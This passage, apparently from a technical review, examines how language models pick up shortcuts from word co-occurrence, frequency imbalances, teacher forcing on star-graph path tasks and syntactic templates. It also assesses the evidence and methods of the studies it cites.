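$$\text{comparison}=\frac{p(t\mid\text{"The capital city of }h\text{ is"})}{p(t'\mid\text{"The capital city of }h\text{ is"})}\qquad
\text{negation}=\frac{p(t\mid\text{"The capital city of }h\text{ is"})}{p(t\mid\text{"The capital city of }h\text{ is not"})}$$

A model that has learned only which words appear together should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio near 1, because the country and its capital appear in both sentences. Models trained on the Narrative texts showed this pattern, but those trained on the Referencing texts gave the capital a clearly lower probability after "is not".

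The researchers also gave the models questions that required them to use the facts in new ways. The results for LLaMA 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, were:

| Test | Example | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with a list of animals | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
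| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two steps | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Both models answer the direct question perfectly, so it cannot distinguish them. The Narrative model did learn something beyond word statistics, since guessing among four animals would be right only 25% of the time. Referencing texts also helped with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B scored about 98% on direct questions about these facts whether it was trained on ordinary statements or Referencing texts. On multi-step questions, it scored 61.3% after training on ordinary statements and 74.6% after training on Referencing texts.

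The researchers undid the effects of fine-tuning one layer at a time to find where the network stored each kind of knowledge. After Narrative training, answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. After Referencing training, they depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. Answers to multiple-choice questions also depended on the lowest third, whichever texts the model had learned from.

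Once a model had learned the Narrative texts, its loss was as low as it could go, so further training gave it no incentive to learn the facts in a more usable form. Zhang, Li and Wu therefore reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their original values and trained the whole model again on the same texts. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple choice and from 38.8% to 51.2% on two-step questions, still far below the results of Referencing training.

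Training only the lowest third of the layers from the start did not have the same benefit. The researchers suspect that those layers then learned the word statistics themselves. If so, the separation between layers depends on how the model is trained. The experiments also cover only fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the same separation develops when a model first learns a fact during pretraining.

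### False answers learned from true statements

A model can learn false answers from data that contain no false statements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied pairs of facts that share most of their words. For instance, "Happy New" continues with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". If the first phrase is far more common, a model may overlook "Groundhog" and continue the second phrase with "Year" as well. The researchers measured this with a relative error rate:

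$$R=\frac{p(\text{common answer}\mid\text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer}\mid\text{common prompt})}$$

They trained models on artificial token sequences in which one of two patterns was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. R rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that ratio, so each doubling added about the same amount. R also rose when the two prompts shared more of their words. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, since R can hardly exceed 1 once the model has learned the common fact.

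*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes another controlled experiment, which used biographies of fictional people and linked surnames to attributes such as place of birth. The surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ increased, models recalled facts about known people less accurately. They also answered more questions about unknown people, even though they had been trained to reply "I don't know".

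A guess based on a surname would often be right in this artificial world, but the model gives it in the same way as a fact it has learned. Methods for detecting false answers also fail for this reason. At high values of ρ, neither the models' confidence nor their internal activity reliably showed which answers were false.

### Current models and the effect of scale

Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, all released between late 2024 and 2025. They measured the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention a question's subject and those that mention the model's answer. When the overlap was larger, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently. Correct answers could explain part of this, since they should also have a large overlap. But in the two smaller models, methods for detecting false answers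 did little better than chance where the overlap was greatest, so confidence was rising on false answers too.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families on questions where a strong association points to the wrong answer. In one example, the model is given a description and has to choose whether it refers to Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description fits both except for a statement that the person did not formulate special relativity, so the correct answer is Fermi. However, "special relativity" is strongly associated with Einstein.

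On 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. The models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. On 500 everyday problems, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. A typical problem asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. People usually walk such a short distance, but here they need to drive because the car has to be at the car wash.

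Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to frequent associations in the training data, but their evidence comes from the models' answers, not from word counts in that data. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They continued training three small models on texts about fictional people and varied how often a shared fact appeared with one person rather than the other. As the imbalance grew, all three models increasingly favoured the person who had appeared more often with the fact mentioned in the question.

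The evidence on scale is mixed because the studies measure different things. Kang and Choi found that larger models were more accurate overall but still did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together. They found the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they had to use word counts from the Pile instead of those models' own training data. In the surname experiment, increasing model size from 100 million to one billion parameters did not help. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* reports that larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, replaced the rare answer with the common one more often, but its models came from several families and differed in more than size.

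Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that scale clearly helped in the OLMo-2 family. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area, while the 13-billion model learned to after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. At its earliest available checkpoint, the 32-billion model still chose mainly by word frequency in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. Scale therefore seems to help models learn the correct rule, but word frequency still influences them while a fact or rule remains poorly learned. Hu and colleagues found that some recent models still follow strong associations on questions designed to provoke this, though the best configuration rarely did.

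### When co-occurrence is good evidence

Words can also appear together because of a real fact that connects them. "Paris" often appears with "France" partly because it is the capital, and a model would struggle to learn this from texts that never mentioned the two together. Whole statements can co-occur in informative ways too. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues study a small model whose training texts tend to group true statements with other true statements and false ones with false ones. Recognising whether a statement is true then helps the model predict what follows, and it learns to represent true and false statements differently.

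We can't tell from a correct answer alone how a model arrived at it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. Asking about someone with a Swedish-sounding name who was born elsewhere would help distinguish the two.

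The strength of a word's influence isn't enough to tell whether an answer is right either. Tong and colleagues neutralised individual keywords in questions about scientists and measured how far the model's preference between two candidates moved. Correct answers should also depend on keywords, and the average change was 0.50 when the original answer was right, compared with 0.45 when it was wrong.

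A better test keeps the subject the same but changes the correct answer. For example, "The capital of Canada is" should end in "Ottawa", and "The largest city in Canada is" should end in "Toronto". A model that relies only on which words often appear near "Canada" would give the same city both times. If we treat each kind of question as an environment, the association between "Canada" and "Toronto" is spurious because it gives the right answer only for largest-city questions. The combination of "Canada" and "capital" still reliably predicts "Ottawa". The negation ratio applies the same idea by adding "not", and reversed or two-step questions test whether the model can use the fact without its familiar wording.

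The change in a model's preference after a keyword is removed can also help identify wrong answers. Tong and colleagues found that removing a misleading keyword that had caused an error often shifted the model towards the correct answer. When the original answer was right, removing the most influential keyword more often left the model without a clear preference. A detector based on this difference ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 91% of the time, on questions for which the model had shown that it could recall the relevant facts. The detector compares two candidate answers, so using it on an open question would first require a plausible alternative to the model's answer.

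## Path finding and what the next-token loss leaves open

A model that answers from companion words could lower its loss further by learning the fact itself, and with more training it often does. But training can also get stuck at the easier rule, as it does in a small path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

### The star-graph task

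A *star graph* has a centre and several arms of equal length. The model receives the centre, the end of one arm and a shuffled list of the graph's edges, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end. Suppose the centre is 4 and the arms are 4→8→1→6 and 4→2→9→5. The edges might be listed in the order 9→5, 4→8, 1→6, 2→9, 4→2, 8→1. If the given end is 5, the correct output is 4, 2, 9, 5.

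The labels and the order of the edges differ between examples, so the model has to learn a method. A simple one is to work backwards from 5. The only edge into 5 comes from 9, the only edge into 9 from 2, and the only edge into 2 from the centre.

Language models usually train on the correct earlier steps, which is called *teacher forcing*. When the model learns to predict the 9, its input already contains 4 and 2, even if it would have written something else. It can find the 9 by looking for the edge that starts at 2, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The rule fails only for the first node after the centre, because every arm starts at the centre.

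With five arms, knowing the goal removes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of uncertainty about the first node. At later steps the goal adds no information, because the previous node and the list of edges already determine the next node. A model that chooses an arm at random and then follows the edges therefore has a loss of about 2.32 bits per path, while a model that works backwards from the goal has none. So the next-token loss favours the correct method, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

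Once the model predicts the later nodes with near certainty, their gradients almost vanish, and only the first node still provides a training signal. Predicting it correctly requires several lookups in a row, and a partly correct sequence of lookups predicts it no better than chance. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations would help. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search would be much shorter for a model inclined to repeat one operation, since this task requires nothing more.

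A model that can't tell which arm leads to the goal minimises its loss by giving each of the five first nodes a probability of one fifth. It then follows the chosen arm without error, so the whole path is correct only if the first node is:

$$\tfrac15\times1\times1\times1=20\%$$

With the correct earlier nodes in its input, the same model would correctly predict (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 80% of the nodes after the centre. Its next-token accuracy therefore makes it look much better at finding paths than it is.

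### Which features are available

Training on correct earlier nodes and generating from the model's own output can count as two environments. The table shows how well three features predict the nodes after the first one, for a model that chooses among five arms at random:

| Feature | Correct earlier nodes | Model's own earlier nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from the previous node | 100% | 20% |
| Path traced back from the goal | 100% | 100% |
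| Memorised details of a training graph | 100% on that graph | No help on new graphs |

The edge from the previous node is a spurious feature across these two environments, while the path traced back from the goal is invariant. But the rule of following that edge correctly predicts every node after the first in the training data, so no way of dividing those data into environments would show that it is spurious. The model also fails to predict the first node even on new graphs from the training distribution, and the edge rule doesn't directly cause that mistake.

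The models nevertheless fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, including the first nodes. They must have memorised those nodes using random features, namely details of individual graphs.

### Results and first remedies

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a recurrent network. On five arms, ordinary training gave accuracies of 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2%. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large on graphs whose arms have four nodes after the centre:

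| Method | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary training, random first node supplied | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Training on the first node alone | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Training with earlier nodes hidden | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Training on the reversed path | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

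The second row shows how often the model follows the supplied arm to its end, whether or not the goal is there. The model almost always does this, except with 20 arms, where it had trouble fitting even the training data.

Hiding the earlier nodes means replacing them with identical dummy tokens, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph and the goal. It can then learn the node next to the goal first and work backwards. The model's accuracy on individual nodes rose in that order during training. But this remedy was unreliable. It failed on graphs with two arms of 19 nodes, and among the models trained from scratch it worked only for the small transformer on the easiest graph.

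Reversing the path makes each step a lookup because only one edge leads into each node. The result shows that these models can learn the necessary operation if the training text presents it one step at a time.

Training on the first node alone removes the edge shortcut, but accuracy stays at chance. The shortcut therefore does harm by removing the training signal from the later nodes, which could otherwise teach the model to trace the path backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure occurs when models learn from stories, where an author must plan the resolution before writing the conflict, but they did not test this.

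### Replications and replies

Other researchers have reproduced the failure. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy under next-token training stayed at 50% on graphs with two arms, regardless of the amount of training data. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports accuracy at the level of random guessing, even though the training loss converged. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation, since a transformer can learn the solution under a slightly different objective.

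But the failure depends on details of the task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed it on graphs with only nine nodes, then made small graphs learnable while still training on the next token. One method hid or replaced some of the earlier nodes during training. Replacing them with random nodes in effect adds an environment where the previous node is unreliable.

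In another method, the question names a node partway along the arm instead of the one at its end. This leaves the edge shortcut fully available, so blocking it is not necessary. Frydenlund's explanation is that the model needs practice on parts of the problem. When the named node is next to the centre, it is itself the answer, and each further step away adds one lookup.

Frydenlund also trained models to match the first node of every arm with its last node before giving the path. The models often identified one node of a pair correctly but could not find its partner, and they solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Since following a known arm involves no choice, Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is tracing an arm, and that the task provides little evidence about planning in general. All of these remedies worked less well on larger graphs, so they show that models can learn the task through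 next-token training, but not that they learn it efficiently.

Huang and colleagues changed the objective by training models to predict one additional token ahead. Accuracy on graphs with two arms rose to 100% with 500,000 examples. They explain this with a simplified two-layer transformer. The extra output reads from the first layer and has to predict the end of the path, which trains that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node before the goal.

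Huang and colleagues tested whether predicting several tokens helps only because it blocks the edge shortcut. They used binary trees, where every node along the path branches, so the previous node no longer determines the next. Next-token training made progress on these trees, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings.

Training models to predict further ahead does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens ahead failed on graphs with five arms, while models that learned the order of upcoming tokens solved the task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect results from training models to predict their own next internal representation. Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens rather than writing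 from left to right, also came close to 100% on five arms, though some runs stagnated.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps a model can learn to trace internally when only the first node provides a training signal. They counted a depth as solved if accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one number of arms. Small transformers reached three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt.

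Xu and colleagues present their result for small transformers as contradicting Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier report of complete failure. However, the shortest arms Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four nodes after the centre, and Xu and colleagues' small transformers also failed at that depth.

Large models trained on five-step graphs could solve graphs of up to eight steps, although training directly on six to eight steps never worked. They could therefore carry out a longer search than they could discover from the first node alone. When they learned to write out the backward path before answering, they solved 20-step graphs after 20 training updates. This limit on discovery matters little for models that reason in writing before they answer.

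### Equal loss, different behaviour

A model that outputs a wrong first node is in a situation that never occurs in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models kept following edges, but a model that instead stopped or returned to the centre would have had the same training loss.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make this point about language models in general in *Position*. The avoidable part of the loss is an average over the contexts in the data, so the model's predictions for a context that never occurs there don't affect this average.

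Their example is a formal language of sequences such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Two rules define it: each sequence has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training data. The model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, calls this *rule extrapolation* and gives the example of completing "bbaab" with an a.

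Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on this language and tested them on every impossible prompt of eight letters. Of the 256 possible prompts, only five can begin a valid sequence that long, so 251 are impossible. The researchers also trained two further sets of models with an extra loss on impossible prompts, one with completions that broke the first rule and one with completions that obeyed it:

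| Training | Loss on valid sequences | Completions with equal numbers of a's and b's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With rule-breaking completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With rule-following completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are close but not identical, and two of the rows come from models trained on additional data. The table therefore shows that very different models can have nearly the same loss, but not that ordinary training would produce all of them. Variation between ordinary runs is more direct evidence, and accuracy on the first rule ranged from 34% to 63% across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this partial success to *inductive biases*, which are tendencies of the architecture and training procedure that favour some solutions over others.

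Few contexts are impossible in natural text, but many are extremely rare. Suppose a context makes up one millionth of the data, and in that context the correct next token has a probability of 90% and the alternative has 10%. A model that swaps these probabilities would usually give the wrong answer in that context, but its average loss would rise by only about 0.0000025 bits.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result about *in-context learning*, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified model of text, long prompts of this kind are so improbable that a predictor can fail on all such prompts of a given length and still come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss.

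### Features that do not help with the next token

The loss also leads models to learn features that seem unnecessary for predicting the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless at a given point in a text if an optimal next-token predictor would not need it there. They ask which part of the gradient causes a model to learn it anyway.

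Consider the model's internal vector at position i. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let $\tilde L_j$ be the same loss with gradients blocked at that vector. The total gradient is then the sum of three parts:

$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\nabla L_i-\nabla\tilde L_i}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla L_j-\nabla\tilde L_j\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\nabla\tilde L_j}_{\text{shared}}$$

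Suppose a story begins "Mia lost her red ball". The direct part of the gradient trains the vector at "red" to help predict "ball". The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use this vector through attention, for instance when the colour matters again three sentences later. The shared part arises because the model uses the same weights at every position. If the weights learn to detect colours because this helps elsewhere, they will also detect them at "red".

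To measure each part's influence, Rofin and colleagues first train a model and find a direction w in its internal vectors that represents the feature. They then repeat the training with the same random seed and order of data. At each step, they compare the feature's current value with its value in the finished model:

$$R=\tfrac12\big(\langle w,r_{\text{now}}\rangle-\langle w,r_{\text{final}}\rangle\big)^2$$

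The influence of each part of an update is the rate at which following it reduces R, summed over training. For example, suppose the feature's value is 0.2 now and 1.0 at the end of training. If the direct part of an update raises the value by 0.01 and the pre-cached part raises it by 0.03, they reduce R by about 0.008 and 0.024, so the pre-cached part gets three times as much credit for that update.

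A simple task shows why the pre-cached part of the gradient matters. The model reads ten random tokens, then has to name the token that most often came directly after "A". Recording at each position whether the previous token was "A" helps with this answer but not with predicting the next random token. When the researchers blocked the pre-cached part, accuracy on the first answer fell from 99% to 76%.

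#### Othello

The researchers next trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. Earlier studies had found that such models represent the board internally, but not reliably. Rofin and colleagues counted an occupied square as useless for the next move if changing the owner of its piece would leave the set of legal moves the same. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient:

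| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part had no detectable influence on useless squares, but the model still learned them through the other two parts. It represented them less accurately than useful squares, which could explain why its representation of the board is unreliable. The measurements cover one training run and 16 central squares.

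#### Syntax and story position

In small models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but hardly affected how well the models represented parts of speech and grammatical roles. The direct part had more influence on those features than the pre-cached part in every layer. The pre-cached part had more influence than the direct part on how well the two middle layers represented how far through the original story a word appeared. These models therefore need pre-cached features to predict text well, but not to learn simple syntax. The experiment doesn't identify most of the features responsible for the difference in loss.

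#### A pretrained language model

Retraining a large model in this way would be too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters. They removed one feature at a single position i and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's predicted probabilities for each later token j. The ratio

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

compares the effect on later tokens with the effect on the next one. Across 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both extremes. The feature with the highest Q responded to class and method definitions in code, which affect much of what follows. However, Q describes only the finished model, so it can't show how a feature originally developed.

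Rofin and colleagues tested whether a high Q indicates that the model is planning its next words by training linear predictors to guess tokens further ahead from Gemma's internal vectors. Features with a high Q contributed less to these predictions than features with a low Q. Much of the information about future words thus seems to come from features that also help predict the next word, though a linear predictor could miss plans that the model stores in a more complicated form.

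These findings are compatible with the failure on star graphs. The pre-cached part of the gradient can train a model to prepare information only while later predictions still need it. On a star graph, the model soon learns to predict each later node almost perfectly from the previous one, so the gradients from those predictions no longer train it to work out the path in advance.

### What the loss determines

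At its exact minimum, the next-token loss determines the model's probabilities in every context that occurs in the data, but not which features the model uses to produce them. In the film-review example, if the actor's name and the wording always indicated the same verdict in training, a model could rely on either one with the same loss, but only the wording would still predict the verdict on the third site. Even two networks that make identical predictions can have different weights, and Reizinger and colleagues note that such networks may respond differently to fine-tuning.

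In practice, training may also stop well above the minimum loss. This happens on star graphs, where the model learns a shortcut even though the invariant feature would give a clearly lower loss. The architecture, the order in which the model learns features and the mix of easy and hard examples then help determine which rule it learns. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on invariant features, particularly in rare contexts. Stronger evidence requires tests in which the candidate features lead to different answers.

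## Questions whose grammar gives away their subject

The grammar of a question can help a model predict the answer. Suppose almost all questions about countries in a training set have the form of "Where is Paris located?", while questions about food take other forms. A model could then learn to answer any question of that form with a country, whatever its words mean. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn such links.

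### Templates and domains

A *syntactic template* is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. "How is Paris governed?" has the same template but needs a different answer. Shaib and colleagues report that a model answered "France" even when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense that roughly fits the template.

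A *domain* is a subject area, such as geography or cuisine. Shaib and colleagues call a template t spuriously predictive in a domain d if it is significantly more common there than in the dataset as a whole. Bayes' rule shows how much such a template reveals about the domain:

$$P(d\mid t)=P(d)\,\frac{P(t\mid d)}{P(t)}$$

Suppose there are four equally common domains, and a template appears in half of the geography questions but in only 5% of those in each other domain. The template then appears in about 16% of all questions, and a question that uses it has a 77% chance of being about geography, compared with 25% for a random question. If only geography questions used the template, the chance would be 100%. A model can lower its training loss by using the template, just as it can by using words that often appear together.

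This definition covers only the training data. The link between a question's grammar and its subject fails when people ask about a familiar subject in a new grammatical form, or use a familiar form to ask about another subject.

Language models seem to represent grammar separately from meaning. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested whether the internal representations of Pythia models alone could be used to pick out a sentence's paraphrase from 70 sentences with the same template but different words. A second test reversed the roles of grammar and meaning. In every layer, different parts of the representation carried the two kinds of information.

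### One template for each relation

Shaib and colleagues used facts from T-REx, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, for their controlled experiment. The training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 relations, such as a place's country or a work's genre. The relations belonged to four domains: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own template.

The researchers kept the wording neutral so that no word would reveal the domain. The statement linking Paris to France, for instance, did not mention countries or locations. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these statements, then changed the statements in four ways and checked whether the models still completed them correctly:

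| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Training wording | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| New template | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

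They also combined facts with statements from other domains, for example by putting Paris into the statement for genres and counting "France" as the correct answer. The table below gives results for the instruction-tuned models. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy with statements for the fact's own relation, and the second is the accuracy with statements from another domain:

| Version | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
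|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| New template | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

The base models, which had no instruction tuning before the experiment, gave similar results. Across all six models, accuracy with the training wording fell by an average of 51 percentage points when the statement came from another domain. So the models had not simply memorised that Paris always goes with France, because that would have worked with any statement.

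Some of the errors show what the models had learned instead. One model correctly completed a statement about Catalonia with "Spain" when the statement had the usual wording for that fact, but answered "province" when the wording came from the relation for what kind of thing something is.

"Province" is hardly a mistake, though. The statement was only that Catalonia was associated with something, so its meaning did not favour "Spain". Apart from the subject, the form of the statement was the only clue in the training data to which relation was wanted. The experiment shows that models learn to use the form when there are few other clues, but not that they would prefer it to an informative word such as "located".

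Comparing environments within this training set would not have helped either, because each relation appeared only with its own template, and that link did not change until the test.

### Grammar or wording

Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models linked templates to domains. But whenever they took a statement from another domain, both the template and the wording changed, so either could have caused the drop.

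The random-word statements separate the template from the wording, because they keep the template but almost none of the wording. In the example above, the only word kept from the training statement is "to". With random words, a statement with the right template did no better than one with a template from another domain. The new-template statements change the grammar but keep some of the wording, including "fundamental association" in the example. With these, the fact's own statement still had an advantage of 9 to 34 points in the instruction-tuned models and 5 to 26 points in the base models.

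This suggests that the models relied at least partly on particular words. It doesn't rule out an effect of grammar, since the random words may have disrupted the models so much that they could no longer use the template. Even with the right template, accuracy on those statements was only 7% to 28% across the six models. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe's MIT News article about the study, describes these results poorly when it says that models often still gave the correct answer to complete nonsense.

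The antonyms are weaker evidence than they seem. Shaib and colleagues take the high accuracy on them as a sign that grammar can override meaning. But in the example, "have" becomes "lack" and "association" becomes "detachment", and the two reversals cancel, since lacking a detachment from something more or less means being associated with it. Other antonym statements do reverse the meaning, such as one in which the subject "rarely connects to" the answer. But there are countless things that Paris rarely connects to, so "France" may still be the most natural completion.

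### A test for trained models

Shaib and colleagues also developed a test for models whose training they did not control. They used tasks from FlanV2, a dataset that presents each task in many fixed phrasings. The two main tasks were to classify the sentiment of short messages and to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Present each example in all the available phrasings and record which ones lead to a correct answer. For that example, those phrasings count as within the domain and the rest as outside it. Drop any example that the model gets right in every phrasing.
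2. Rewrite each phrasing with synonyms, antonyms, random words or a new template.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on the rewritten phrasings within and outside the domain.

The researchers then match the pattern of scores to one of six behaviours. A model that has linked words to a domain should do well with synonyms in that domain, but badly with antonyms, random words and anything outside the domain. A model that has linked grammar to a domain should also do well with antonyms and random words, but only within the domain. A model that has memorised which answer goes with which input should do well everywhere. The other three categories are correct behaviour, memorised prompts and failure to learn the task.

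The first figure in each cell below is accuracy within the domain and the second is accuracy outside it:

| Model | Sentiment, synonyms | Sentiment, random words | Inference, synonyms | Inference, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 15% → 14% | 61% → 46% | 33% → 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 83% → 56% | 84% → 81% | 60% → 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% → 44% | 25% → 44% | 53% → 22% | 63% → 50% |
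| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 50% → 50% | 44% → 21% | 89% → 74% |

With synonyms, accuracy fell by 15 to 56 points for every model except Llama 4 Maverick. On two further tasks, summarising news and judging common sense, it fell by 16 to 43 points for the three models with reported results.

These drops are hard to interpret because the test defines "within the domain" by whether the model succeeds. Suppose a model fails with one phrasing only because that phrasing is confusing. A version with synonyms will probably be confusing too, so the model will do worse on it than on a synonym version of a phrasing that worked. The test would then show a drop even if the model had never linked any template to any subject.

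Some of the samples also look very small. GPT-4o mini's four in-domain sentiment scores, including those for antonyms and new templates, are all multiples of one eighth after rounding, and its out-of-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. A handful of prompts would produce such scores, but the paper doesn't report their sample sizes.

Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these two tasks. On sentiment, its accuracy within the domain was 85% with synonyms, 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. This pattern is closer to what the researchers describe as a link between words and a domain than to a link between grammar and a domain. They acknowledge that their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because they could not confirm what those models trained on.

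### Guessing what the question meant

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be relying on the template. It may also have treated the sentence as a garbled question about Paris and guessed what was most likely being asked, much as people do with a badly typed message.

GPT-4o's results on sentence inference fit the second explanation better. It scored 89% with random words and 44% with synonyms, and it still scored 74% when the random words followed a phrasing it had failed on. A learned link to the template doesn't explain why random words would work better than synonyms. The random words replaced the instruction, so if the two sentences to compare were still in the prompt, GPT-4o could have worked out the task from them.

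When GPT-4o mini was asked what was "not the attitude" of a message, it replied that the attitude was positive. The "not" changes the meaning, so the reply is wrong if the question is read literally. But the prompt contained the message and three possible sentiment labels, and it would be odd to ask for a label that doesn't apply. The model may have overlooked the "not", or it may have answered the question that people usually ask.

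Other research shows that language models are good at such guesses. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in various texts with invented ones, keeping the word order and endings such as "-ing". Given a sports report in which someone had "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", Gemini 2.5 Pro restored "88 receptions for 884 yards". The report had appeared the same day, so the model could not have memorised it. Here the task required the model to use grammar to work out the meaning. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) likewise concludes that models handle garbled prompts by filtering out noise and inferring the meaning from the remaining words.

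A model may also notice that a question is nonsensical and still answer it. According to *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), models that can recognise a flawed question often answer it anyway unless the prompt tells them to check for flaws.

Shaib and colleagues' six behaviours do not include sensibly guessing the intended question. A model that always guessed correctly would do well on every version, within and outside the domain, so the test would classify it as having memorised the answers. The researchers interpret Llama 4 Maverick's steady scores on sentence inference as memorisation, but good guessing could produce the same pattern.

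A better test would use a meaningful question with the same template but a different answer. If a model answered "France" to "How is Paris governed?", that could not be called a sensible guess. Shaib and colleagues give the example of a question about Parisian food in the geography template, where "France" would again be the wrong answer. But their controlled experiment measured how often the model kept its original answer when the statement changed, and none of the neutral statements clearly required a different answer.

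### More varied grammar

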